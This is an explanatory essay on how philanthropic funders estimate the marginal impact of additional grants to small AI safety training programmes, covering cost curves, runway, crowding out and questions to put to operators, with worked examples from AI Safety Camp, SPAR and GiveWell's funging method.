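# How funders estimate the marginal impact of additional grants to small AI safety training programmes

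## Marginal grants, training programmes and their funders

AI safety is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Training programmes teach newcomers the field's problems and methods and help them find jobs. Participants usually pay little or nothing, so operators (the people who run a programme and apply for its funding) depend on philanthropic grants. When an operator asks for a further $50,000 or $200,000, the funder has to estimate the grant's marginal impact, which is how much the extra money would change the programme's results.

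Average impact is the programme's total results divided by its total spending, which an operator can work out from past accounts. It can be much higher or lower than marginal impact.

Suppose a programme spends $300,000 a year. Staff, curriculum and venue cost $180,000 regardless of how many people attend, and the other $120,000 covers 20 participants at $6,000 each. Four of the 20 go on to work in AI safety and would not have done so otherwise. Each of these four is a counterfactual entrant, where the counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or the training place. The average cost per counterfactual entrant is therefore $75,000.

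Now the operator asks for $60,000 to add ten places. The programme has already paid its fixed costs, so the whole grant pays for places. If the ten extra participants do as well as the first 20, two of them become counterfactual entrants, at $30,000 each. But operators admit their strongest applicants first. If each extra participant has only a one in 20 chance of entering the field because of the programme, the grant produces half an entrant in expectation, at a cost of $120,000 per entrant. The extra places cost less per entrant than the existing average of $75,000 only if that chance is above 8%. The existing average is the same in both cases, so a funder who knows only that figure cannot tell which case applies.

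A very small programme may not run at all without the grant. In that case, the grant's marginal impact is the impact of the whole programme, so the marginal and average figures for that year are the same.

### What the programmes are

A part-time online course takes a few hours of reading and discussion a week, usually for a month or two. It reaches students and people in other professions who want to find out whether the field suits them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation founded in 2022, runs well-known courses of this kind. Project camps such as AI Safety Camp put small teams to work on a research question, often online and alongside a job or a degree. People join when they know the basics and want to find out whether they can do research. Mentored full-time fellowships, in which an experienced researcher supervises each participant for weeks or months, suit people who are already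 close to employable. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists one such fellowship, which runs for eight weeks in San Francisco and pays for flights, housing and food.

Costs rise steeply along that sequence. An online course needs facilitators and software, so a place probably costs between a few hundred dollars and the low thousands. A camp costs about the same unless it pays stipends or brings its teams together in person. A full-time fellowship has to replace a salary and often provide housing, so a place costs tens of thousands of dollars. These are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the expenses each format involves. For comparison, the running totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* imply an average of about $63,000 for its Career Transition Grants, which pay individuals to move into the field full-time.

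MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) has the best-known record of any fellowship. It is much larger than the programmes discussed here, but small programmes have published nothing comparable. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) quotes an account of its growth by Alexander Berger, who heads the funder Coefficient Giving. In 2019 MATS's forerunner was a student side project with a first grant of $250,000, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people per cohort, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Five fellows for $250,000 would have looked poor on any cost-per-entrant measure at the time, so a grant to a small programme is partly a bet on what the programme may become. However, Berger chose MATS as an example because it succeeded. EA Funds, the grantmaking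 arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest.

### The funders in late 2026

Six sources of money matter most for small programmes, or did until recently. The figures below come mainly from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, and averages are calculated by simple division.

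| Funder | Recent volume | Grant size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m in 2025, about $1bn expected in 2026 | $12,000 to $160m | Open call that covers training programmes; decisions within three months |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m across 20 grants in 2025 | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | Closed in August 2026; a successor fund is open |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63.1m across 115 grants in its 2026 main round | About $550,000 on average | Main round over; faster grants available between rounds |
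| Manifund regrantors | $2m from 13 people in 2025 | About $15,000 on average since 2023 | Raising $2m–$5m for 2026 |
| grantmaking.ai | $1m to 33 of 581 applications | $5,000–$50,000 | Round closed in July; no second round announced |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | $4.3m across 1,359 grants | Up to $20,000, about $3,200 on average | Open at any time |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. It usually finds grantees through its own research, but it also keeps a standing call for "capacity-building" proposals, including ones for training and mentorship programmes.

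For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious first place for a small new project to apply. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. Its outgoing lead explains in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that it was closing because the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and because the grants they liked best often caused legal trouble for their host organisation. About $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round in which several donors share a pool of evaluators. About $0.9 million more goes to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which funds training among other kinds of field-building and typically gives less than $150,000. The new fund had published no grants by 1 November, so its standards are still unknown.

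The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time evaluators to recommend how its donors' money should go. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor until Moskovitz joined him for the 2026 main round. Manifund is a platform for public funding proposals, and its regrantors are individuals who each receive a pot of money and decide alone where it goes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends the scheme with a marginal argument of its own: many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed. (Manifund was raising money for regranting when it published this, and it offers successful past grants as support, not a comparison with professionals.)

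grantmaking.ai is a public database of funding opportunities that ran a single $1 million round in summer 2026 with one donor's money. BlueDot's grants began as small sums for its own course participants, mostly for computing costs. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, the scheme now also pays for events and meetups, takes about five days to decide, and still favours people with some tie to BlueDot or the wider community. A rapid grant could cover a pilot course. For the first six to 12 months of a new organisation, BlueDot has separate Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

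The six funders draw on fewer than six independent sources of money. Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, he and Tallinn both pay into Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. This overlap matters for crowding out, where one funder's grant replaces money that another would have given.

### The shortage of grantmakers

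Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient for two and a half years before moving to the Astralis Foundation, another funder, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He says he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. His count rises to 70 to 90 if he includes programme leaders and advisers. The sums they handle are growing fast. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that he expected the organisation to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year, plus more from other donors it advises.

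If 50 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $20 million. Hazell guesses that a third of his time at Coefficient went on things other than grants, which would leave each person perhaps 1,200 hours a year for grantmaking, or about $17,000 moved per hour. At that rate, a $50,000 grant to a training programme would get roughly three hours, including the time to read the application and write up the recommendation. Grantmakers don't ration their time this literally, but they are under pressure to spend little of it on small grants. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, says that large institutions often find it hard to evaluate grants of $5,000 to $50,000 cost-effectively. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post adds that the legal and operational cost of grantmaking rises with the number of grants, whatever their size.

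Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund rejected or left too long in the queue because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient has also been moving staff from incoming applications to active grantmaking, in which they decide what the field lacks and recruit a founder to build it. This takes far more staff time per dollar, so Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals to make room for it.

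Scott Alexander, a writer who has served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pressed Muehlhauser on this, asking why well-regarded organisations such as MATS still have room for another $10 million if money is plentiful. Muehlhauser offered several reasons, two of which concern the margin. An organisation may be able to put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which it still makes grants). Or it may only recently have become able to take more money and still use it well enough, and Coefficient cannot re-investigate such claims for every grantee every few months. Even the largest funder therefore often relies on an out-of-date estimate of what additional money would achieve.

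Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, questioned whether the shortage is real in a comment under the same post. He extrapolated from an older count to about 1,400 people working full-time in AI safety and assumed there were 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, a figure he got from a chatbot, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and renewals for established grantees ought to be quick.

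A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 is probably too low and that the ratio compares the wrong things. cb argued that the relevant number is how many people could be working in the field if somebody funded them, and that grantmakers spend much of their time finding and recruiting those people. Renewals take time too, because grantmakers help with plans and hiring. Abramovitch answered that if the field is short of good opportunities rather than money, perhaps some grantmakers should leave and create them. In July, Aaron Scher similarly argued that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity, and that the case for hiring more grantmakers depends on active grantmaking working well, for which he had seen no good evidence. In *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead doubts that "evaluator hours" are the largest bottleneck and puts more weight on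 the field's ability to notice important things that it currently underrates.

Abramovitch's ratio counts people who already have funding, but a grantmaker's workload depends on how many people apply. The grantmaking.ai round received nearly 18 applications for every one it funded. The same round also gives the sceptics some support, since Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 projects and only 33 received grants. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, so at this end of the market money ran short even after projects had been reviewed. Hazell and Muehlhauser were also both writing to recruit grantmakers.

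The dispute matters less for small training programmes than its intensity suggests. Properly investigating a $30,000 grant takes a good fraction of the time needed for a $3 million grant, and it would even if there were twice as many grantmakers. Small grants will therefore get rough estimates, and it matters which parts of the estimate grantmakers spend their few available hours on.

### The chain of estimation

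Most funders do not write the estimate down as a formula. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a career guide from an organisation that Coefficient largely funds, describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than other impact-focused giving. Grantmakers lean on heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and keep back-of-the-envelope sums for sub-problems. But anyone who judges a grant by the difference it makes is committed to some view on each link of the same chain: the grant, the part of it that others would not have replaced, the extra activity this pays for, the extra entrants who result, and the value of their work. As a product:

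$$\text{marginal impact} = G \times s \times p \times e \times v$$

Here *G* is the grant in dollars, *s* the share of it that no other funder would have supplied, *p* the number of extra training places per dollar, *e* the number of counterfactual entrants per extra place, and *v* the value of one entrant's work.

If other funders would have covered 30% of the $60,000 request, only $42,000 of the grant is additional, which pays for seven places at $6,000 each. If one in ten of those participants becomes a counterfactual entrant, the grant yields 0.7 entrants, or one for about every $86,000 granted. This formula leaves out the value of whatever other funders do with the money they save, and any benefit from people entering the field earlier than they otherwise would have.

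The last term is as open to dispute as the others. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of infrastructure for finding and developing people, but too few organisations that can put them to work. If that is right, an additional trained person is worth less than past ones were, at least until more of those organisations exist. Because the terms are multiplied together, a funder who could be wrong by a factor of two on each of *s*, *p* and *e* could be wrong by a factor of eight on the number of entrants, even before estimating the value of their work.

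## What a programme would do with more money

In the formula above, *p* is the number of extra training places per dollar. Last year's average is a poor guide to it, because costs rarely rise smoothly. The next $10,000 may pay for 20 more places, or it may cover half of a salary and add no places until the programme raises the other half.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists room for more funding among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. Its example is a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but might not be able to use millions productively. A training programme with two organisers can reach this limit at much smaller sums, because the organisers soon have as much work as they can handle.

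### How costs grow with size

Some costs, such as a website or an annual audit, are fixed, and others, such as meals and facilitators' fees, rise with each participant. Staff and venue costs rise in steps. One organiser can look after 30 people about as easily as 25, but at some point the programme needs another organiser.

Suppose a programme has fixed costs of *F*, spends *c* on each participant, and needs one organiser at salary *S* for every *m* participants. The cost of *n* places is then

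$$C(n) = F + c\,n + S\left\lceil \frac{n}{m} \right\rceil$$

where the half-brackets mean "round up to the next whole number". Just after a hire, an extra place costs only *c*. Once the organisers are fully occupied, the next place costs *c* plus a whole salary.

AI Safety Camp published unusually clear figures when it raised money for its 11th edition in January 2025. The organisers said what they would do at four levels of funding, and estimated that they also had $21,000 left over from earlier camps. The table's last column divides each additional block of money by the number of projects it adds.

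| New money | What it would pay for | Projects | Cost per added project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | A basic income for two organisers, who support projects informally | 10 | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | A full edition run by two organisers | 25 | about $1,700 |
| $70,000 | A third organiser | 35 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | Stipends for participants | 40 | $46,000 |

A donor who divided $300,000 by 40 would get an average of $7,500 per project. The last block costs about six times that per added project, while each of the first three costs less than half the average.

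Counting projects is a poor way to measure the value of that last block, though, because most of it goes to people who would be on the other 35 projects anyway. The organisers argue that stipends make participants more committed and let young researchers drop their side jobs. A commenter under Remmelt's *We don't want to post again* (2025) suspected that stipends made up over 80% of the cost and brought less than 20% of the benefit. Linda Linsefors, one of the camp's organisers, replied that they made up 76% of the full budget and brought not much more than 20% of the value. On those figures, a dollar spent on the rest of the camp does roughly 13 times as much as a dollar spent on stipends. Her estimate is quick, but it is more believable because it goes against her programme's fundraising interest.

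The camp would pay stipends to research leads first, then to team members in low-income countries, then to everyone else. For the tenth edition, these stipends would have cost up to $36,000, $28,000 and $78,000 respectively. Linsefors thought that stipends for people from low-income countries were probably cost-effective, but that money for future camps should come before stipends for the rest.

### Remote programmes and the supply of mentors

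SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) shows how far a programme can grow without stipends or a venue. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for part-time, online projects lasting three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, by its own count about 50% more than in the previous round. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, says in a job advert, *Head of SPAR*, that each cohort has over 400 mentees and 130 mentors, chosen from more than 2,000 applicants. SPAR is much larger than the programmes discussed here, but a small programme can copy its design.

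Growing a programme costs little in cash. Kairos' *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* lists pay of $25 to $45 an hour for help running the programme. A contractor working 15 hours a week through a 13-week round would cost between $5,000 and $9,000. At AI Safety Camp's rates, stipends for one team of four cost about $4,900, including administration fees.

That sum leaves out mentors' time. According to SPAR's *Mentor*, a call for volunteers, mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week. Over 13 weeks, 130 mentors would give between 3,400 and 17,000 hours. If an hour of an experienced researcher's time is worth $75, which is probably low, a round uses between $250,000 and $1.3 million of donated labour. Mentors get some of that value back through help with their own research and practice in managing people. But a funder who counts only dollars will find any programme with volunteer mentors very cheap.

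Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, counted the burden a project places on other people, including its use of collaborators' time, as part of cost-effectiveness. A grantmaker can do the same by asking where the extra mentors will come from. If they would otherwise have supervised people in another programme, the grant moves places from that programme and adds fewer new ones than the application claims.

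More money often can't fix a shortage of mentors quickly. An operator with funds for 40 more participants but only enough mentors for ten can pay mentors, spend staff time recruiting them, or put more people in each group. Pay helps least with researchers at AI companies, who already earn a lot. Larger groups keep up the number of places but make each one less valuable, and this loss won't be visible in a budget that shows only places per dollar.

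### Money for survival and runway

A grant that adds no places may still matter a great deal if it extends a programme's runway, which is how long the programme can keep going on the money it has. A programme with three months of runway can't offer anyone a year's contract, book a cheap venue early or promise mentors a second round, and its organisers may be looking for other jobs.

AI Safety Camp argues for continued funding partly on the grounds that, if its organisers leave, it would cost more for somebody else to rebuild the programme from scratch than to keep it running through years with little funding. This is plausible for a programme whose main assets are its organisers' experience and contacts, but less so for one that teaches a public curriculum, which a new team could pick up in a month or two. The argument also depends on somebody wanting the programme later.

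Suppose a $30,000 reserve cuts the chance that a programme closes this year from 20% to 10%. If closure would mean six fewer people entering the field before a replacement was running, the reserve adds 0.6 of an entrant in expectation, or one for every $50,000. This overstates the reserve's cost, because in most years the programme still has the money at the end and can ask for less next time. But extending a reserve from 12 months of expenses to 18 probably changes little unless something goes badly wrong.

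### Constant, diminishing and stepped returns

Let *V(B)* be the value of a programme's results when its total budget is *B*. A grant of *G* that nobody else would have replaced is worth

$$V(B + G) - V(B)$$

so everything depends on the shape of *V* just above the present budget.

Returns are constant when each further dollar does as much as the one before. An online course comes close if it has already paid its fixed costs, has plenty of good applicants on a waiting list, and can find facilitators easily. The cost per place, excluding fixed costs, is then a good guide to what the next grant would achieve. Half the grant should also produce roughly half the benefit, so a funder can fund part of a request without getting much less per dollar.

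With diminishing returns, each dollar adds less than the last, usually because the operator has paid for the most useful things first. AI Safety Camp's budget follows this pattern overall. The next people admitted may also be weaker, which would make returns fall faster. A funder in this position should pay for each block of spending that is good enough and stop at the first that isn't. The programme's record is a poor guide to the value of the next block, because it reflects money spent on better ones.

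A stepped curve is flat for a stretch and then jumps. If a residential programme needs a second house to admit anyone else, and the house costs $40,000, a $20,000 grant produces nothing this year unless another $20,000 arrives. The funder should pay for the whole house, find someone to share the cost, or give nothing towards it, since any of these is better than paying for half and leaving the rest unfunded.

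After a hire, most small programmes have room to add places until they reach a limit, and then the cycle repeats. Meanwhile, the value of each extra place gradually falls. Where a programme is in this pattern depends on facts that the operator knows and the funder doesn't, such as how tired the organisers are and how many mentors have agreed to take part.

### What to ask an operator

A request for one sum gives the funder one point on the curve. Asking for plans at several levels gives the rest, and an operator who has thought about next year can answer in an hour or so. A reasonable set of questions is:

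1. How much money do you have for the coming year, counting firm promises, and how long would it last?
2. If you raise nothing more, what will happen, and when? What would each organiser do instead?
3. What is the smallest grant that would change your plans?
4. What would you do with half of what you are asking for, with all of it, and with twice as much? Give the number of places, the staff and the dates for each.
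5. If the grant came in a fifth short, what would you cut first?
6. If it came in a fifth larger, what would you add first?
7. Who would do the extra work, and have they agreed? How many more participants could your present staff and mentors handle?
8. What did you plan to spend last year, what did you spend, and why do the two differ?

Funders should ask early what the programme would do if it raised nothing, because an operator who has just described an ambitious plan may describe anything less as a disaster. Asking what each organiser would do instead also makes the answer more concrete, since "we would have to close" could mean that the organisers have job offers or that they would carry on at weekends.

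Questions 5 and 6 are the most useful for their length. What a programme would cut first shows what the last dollars of its request would fund, and what it would add first shows what slightly more money would fund. The last dollars matter much less if the operator would cut the opening dinner than if it would cut a cohort.

Take a hypothetical part-time research course that runs two cohorts a year. Its fixed costs are $5,000, each place costs $500, and each organiser earns $17,500 and can handle 30 participants a year. Last year two organisers ran 40 places for $60,000. They have $20,000 in hand and have asked for $40,000 to keep going. Their answers might look like this:

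| Grant | What the operator would do | Places in the year | Cost per added place |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | One organiser runs the spring cohort, then the course closes | 15 | – |
| $17,500 | One organiser stays all year and runs both cohorts | 30 | $1,167 |
| $40,000 | Both organisers stay and the course keeps its present size | 40 | $2,250 |
| $50,000 | The same organisers fill 20 more places | 60 | $500 |
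| $82,500 | A third organiser joins | 90 | $1,083 |
| $150,000 | Each participant gets a $750 stipend | 90 | No places added |

The smallest useful grant is $17,500. If the operator received less than the full $40,000, it would cut the second organiser first. It would use any additional money first to add places to the existing cohorts. This would require two facilitators beyond the current four, and one of the two has agreed.

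Beyond the $40,000 requested, another $10,000 would add 20 places at $500 each, because the salaries are already paid. Even if each added participant were worth only half as much as a current one, the cost would be equivalent to $1,000 a place, which is less than any other line in the table. A funder would miss this option by approving the request without asking what the programme would do with more money.

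Because of these steps, there are also some grant sizes a funder should avoid. A $35,000 grant pays for the second organiser but leaves too little for more participants, so the course has 30 places, the same number as with $17,500. The $17,500 block is worth more than its 15 places alone, because without it there would be no course next year. A grantmaker needs descriptions of these outcomes before estimating their probabilities.

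### How funders ask in practice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has come closest to this approach. In its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which it has since replaced, the fund asked charities for a base amount that they were fairly confident of using, the smallest and largest grants worth considering, and an explanation of how their plans would change with about half the base amount. Charities could add an "ambitious request" with its own budget. For both the base and the ambitious plan, the fund asked how confident they were of spending the money as described, preferably as percentages. It also asked about available funds, other fundraising and past refusals.

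If an applicant entered a minimum of $10,000 and the fund's process allocated only $5,000, the money went to other applicants. An operator who inflated the minimum could end up with nothing, while one who set it too low could end up with a grant too small to change anything. Unlike most application questions, this one therefore gave applicants a good reason to answer honestly.

The fund can use this much detail because it compares applicants by the value of each additional dollar. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until August 23rd*, an announcement of an earlier round, evaluators draw a curve of that value for each application. An operator's description of what would happen at half funding is evidence of the curve's shape.

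Manifund returns donors' pledges if a project doesn't reach its minimum. This helps when costs rise in steps, because donors don't end up paying for only part of a step. In early 2026, Ellen asked for between $20,000 and $90,000 in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations one for one, so the full goal would bring in $180,000. The first $126,000 was for basic operating costs, including organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The rest was for runway, and if donors met the full goal, the camp would look for another organiser.

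Even with matching, the $20,000 minimum comes to $40,000, less than a third of those operating costs. A minimum on Manifund is the amount at which the operator would accept the money, which may be less than the programme needs to run. A donor still has to ask what would happen if funding fell between the two. The camp had answered that well a year earlier with its four levels, but its later appeal gives less detail about what a partly funded edition would look like.

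The grantmaking.ai round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000. In the comments on Brooks (2026), *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, someone who volunteered on AI safety projects alongside a full-time job wrote that $5,000 would change nothing for them, but that enough money to quit the job would. They suggested pledges that take effect only when other funders have pledged enough. Brooks answered that such a person should ask for what they need, perhaps $30,000 for six months, and set that as the minimum. This works if one funder can pay the full sum, but several funders with $10,000 each to spare would need something like Manifund's threshold.

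Coefficient Giving relies more on conversation. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, its open call that covers training programmes, describes a form about the applicant, the project and the activities that need money, followed by further questions. In the governance call, applicants who passed the early stages worked out a final budget with the person investigating the grant. A conversation can go deeper than a form, but it takes up grantmakers' time, which is scarce.

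Charity evaluators in other fields have worked on this problem for longer. GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities, estimates what a charity will receive from other sources and compares it with what the charity could spend well. In some years it has also ranked parts of the gap between the two by how likely a lack of money, rather than of staff or government permission, was to limit the work. Animal Charity Evaluators has asked charities how they would use additional money and then judged the plans itself. Both spend far more time on each charity than a grantmaker can spend on a $30,000 grant. A grantmaker with less time can still subtract expected income first and judge each planned use separately.

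### Why operators ask for too much or too little

Operators know more about their programmes than funders do, and they need the money. If they expect funders to trim budgets, they will pad them. They also have reason to describe any shortfall as a threat to the whole programme, because "we will close" is more persuasive than "we will run a slightly worse cohort". Brooks points out that nobody can tell from outside whether a project already has all the money it needs or requires $30,000 to survive another quarter.

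Rules about grant size can lead programmes to request more or less than they need. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and wanted other funders to take on smaller projects, although it would still consider those that others had refused. A programme that needs $120,000 would be tempted to inflate its request to reach that range. If a funder capped grants at $50,000, the same programme would be tempted to present less than half of its plan as the whole.

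Closure warnings are common, and some are surely sincere. In January 2024 AI Safety Camp announced that its organisers were running the ninth edition without funds, had no savings left to do so again, and would not run a tenth without money. A year later they were raising money for the 11th, and wrote in the title of their appeal that they didn't want to post such a warning again. The camp's survival doesn't show that the first warning was a bluff, because donors responded to it, with $65,500 through Manifund alone, and nobody found out what the organisers would have done without the money. Their unpaid work on the ninth edition shows that they will sometimes carry on without pay, but it also makes it more likely that they could no longer afford to.

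Apart Research, which trains technical people around the world to publish AI safety research, began the summary of a funding appeal with "Funding ends June 2025". Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that the appeal raised $135,000, of which $100,000 came from Richard Ngo, one of the regrantors. He said he gave because Apart had done this kind of outreach well, and he didn't mention the deadline. It seems right to judge a programme's worth before considering its deadline, since imminent closure is no reason to fund a programme that isn't worth funding.

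Asking for too little gets less attention, because nobody complains about a modest request. Operators may fear that asking for a large sum will get the whole application rejected. They may also be so used to small grants that they no longer plan for larger ones, like the organisers in the example above who asked only for enough to keep going. These requests commonly budget too little for salaries. AI Safety Camp's $40,000 level assumed salaries of $30,500 for each of two organisers, and its $15,000 level assumed $18,000 each. Such a budget keeps the cost per project very low, but only for as long as the organisers don't leave for better-paid jobs.

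A funder who rewards the lowest cost per place will encourage organisers to underpay themselves. The funder could usefully ask what the programme would cost if the organisers earned what they could get elsewhere, and whether they expect to still be running it in two years.

### Checking the answers

The easiest way to check a budget is to recalculate it from the programme's own figures. AI Safety Camp offered $1,500 to each research lead and $1,000 to each team member, plus a 9% administration fee. For 40 leads and 110 team members, the total is about $185,000. The budget's stipend block was $230,000, which the organisers said would "safely" cover stipends for the 150 or more people they expected. The extra $45,000 may be a sensible margin for a larger cohort, but it is more than the entire block for a third organiser, so a donor should ask about it.

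A programme's past plans are the best evidence about its present one, if the funder can get them. The camp reported raising $103,000 in the 12 months before its appeal, and its tenth edition had 32 projects. A plan to run 35 projects on $70,000 of new money and a $21,000 surplus fits that record. The funder could check the plan better by comparing last year's budget with last year's accounts, in the same categories. If an operator planned two hires, made one, and returned the leftover money or explained where it went, the funder learns a lot about the next budget.

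Funders don't always keep this evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, so it can learn whether an earlier forecast was right only if a later applicant or evaluator brings it up. Recipients in the grantmaking.ai round must publish short quarterly updates, which should give the next funder something to compare. In its governance call, Coefficient counted a history of finishing projects on time and within budget in favour of general support.

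Referees can provide facts that a programme's financial accounts don't show. A former mentor can say whether the organisers were overstretched, and a facilitator can say whether groups of 10 could have been expanded to 12. Operators choose referees who like them, so specific questions such as "Would another organiser have made a difference last spring?" work better than general ones such as "Is this a good programme?", which are easier to answer with praise.

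Paying in stages limits what the funder loses if a plan fails, but it can also cause the plan to fail, because an operator with six months of guaranteed money can't honestly offer a new organiser a one-year contract. Milestones work best when they are early and within the operator's control, such as signing up ten mentors or opening applications by March. Jobs that participants get make a bad milestone because most of them come long after the second payment is due.

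A small first grant gives the funder information as well as results. According to Manifund's records, Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, in four payments between July and December 2025. The first was $20,000 and the last was $32,000. AI Digest isn't a training programme, but a regrantor could fund a course in the same way, one cohort at a time. Coefficient's governance call allowed for larger renewals after evidence of success, and sometimes for a top-up before the first grant ended.

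Small trial grants work poorly when a programme's costs rise in steps. If a programme needs $40,000 to hire anyone, a $10,000 grant tests whether the operator can cope with too little money. The funder should choose a trial that $10,000 can complete, such as a single cohort run by existing staff.

No funder will do all of this in the roughly three hours per $50,000 grant estimated earlier. That is just about enough time to email the questions, do the arithmetic, read last year's accounts and make one reference call. Staged payments add almost no time at the start, though they take some later.

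### Reshaping the request

Grantmakers can also change an applicant's plan. Hazell says it is a misconception that they only accept or reject applications. He describes asking applicants for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, making a grant longer or shorter, suggesting a role that the applicant hadn't thought of, and pushing people to be more ambitious. The second half of a grant can also depend on milestones.

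This can matter more than a better estimate of the original request. Suppose AI Safety Camp had asked one funder for the full $300,000, for 40 projects with stipends for those who wanted them. The funder could have offered $70,000 for an edition with 35 projects, plus $28,000 for stipends in low-income countries. A second edition on the same terms would cost another $119,000, because the surplus would be gone. For $217,000, the funder would get 70 projects over two years, and the organisers would know that they had jobs. If two years seemed too long a commitment, the funder could make the second payment depend on how the first edition went.

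For the hypothetical course, the obvious change is to offer $50,000 instead of the $40,000 the operator requested, on condition that the two extra facilitators have agreed. A grantmaker who liked the course could also promise to consider funding the third organiser after the larger cohorts had run.

However, operators find it hard to refuse a funder's suggestions. Hazell warns that a badly worded email from a grantmaker can carry more weight than its author intends. An operator who hears that a funder would like a policy track may well decide that the programme needs one, and the new budget then reflects the guess of a grantmaker who doesn't run the programme. Funders can reduce that risk by getting the operator's own plans for each funding level before proposing any changes, and by asking what the operator would drop to make room for each change.

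## Whether other funders would have paid anyway

Suppose a course would use an extra $50,000 well, but another funder would have given it the same amount a month later. The first funder's grant then adds no training places. It leaves the second funder with $50,000 to spend on something else, and the grant's impact is the value of that spending.

With several funders in the field, nobody knows in advance which case applies, so the estimate has to average over both:

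$$\text{impact} = G\,[(1-p)\,a + p\,u]$$

*G* is the size of the grant. *p* is now the probability that another funder would have paid for the same activity (the earlier formula used the letter for places per dollar). *a* is the value of the activity per dollar, and *u* is the value per dollar of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. Dividing by *Ga* gives the fraction of the grant's apparent value that survives crowding out:

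$$1 - p\left(1 - \frac{u}{a}\right)$$

If there is a 40% chance that another funder would have paid for the course, and that funder's next-best use of the money is half as good, the grant keeps 80% of its apparent value. If the next-best use is worthless, the grant keeps 60%. If it is as good as the course, the grant keeps its full value, however likely the other funder was to pay.

When several funders might pay, *p* is the chance that at least one of them would. Two funders with independent chances of 30% and 20% give a *p* of 44%. But AI safety funders talk to each other and often share donors, so they tend to like the same programmes. If the second funder would only pay for programmes the first would also fund, *p* is 30%.

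### GiveWell's method

GiveWell has published the fullest treatment of this problem in its work on global health charities. It calls crowding out "funging" and uses "leverage" for the opposite, where a grant draws in money that others would have spent elsewhere.

GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) works through a $1 million grant to Malaria Consortium to give young children in Burkina Faso preventive medicine during the malaria season. GiveWell values this work at 0.105 units per dollar, where one unit is the value of doubling a person's consumption for a year. It guesses that there is a 50% chance that two larger malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, would pay if it didn't. If they would have, GiveWell's grant frees their money for things worth about 0.015 units per dollar, and so achieves about 90,000 units less than the 105,000 it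 seems to. Because the chance of this is 50%, the expected reduction is 45,000 units, or 43% of the grant's apparent value.

The grant also uses about $118,000 of the Burkina Faso government's resources, mostly staff time, which would have produced about 600 units elsewhere. To correct separately for leverage, GiveWell deducts half of those units, a 0.3% deduction, because there is a 50% chance that another funder's campaign would have used the same staff anyway.

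The chance that another funder would have paid varies a lot from place to place. In GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), it is 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. In Sokoto, GiveWell estimates that the malaria programme is about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, compared with 11 times in Togo. GiveWell valued the larger funders' alternative spending at about 14% of the programme's value. On that figure, the grant keeps 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo, so crowding out explains a little under a twofold difference in cost-effectiveness, and other differences between the two places explain the rest.

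GiveWell took several years to settle on this way of counting. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the change with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills", which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, and the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. Counting both costs in full gives $10 per life saved. Halving the government's cost, because its money would otherwise have done half as much good per dollar, gives $7.50. GiveWell now counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives from the benefit, which gives about $6.67.

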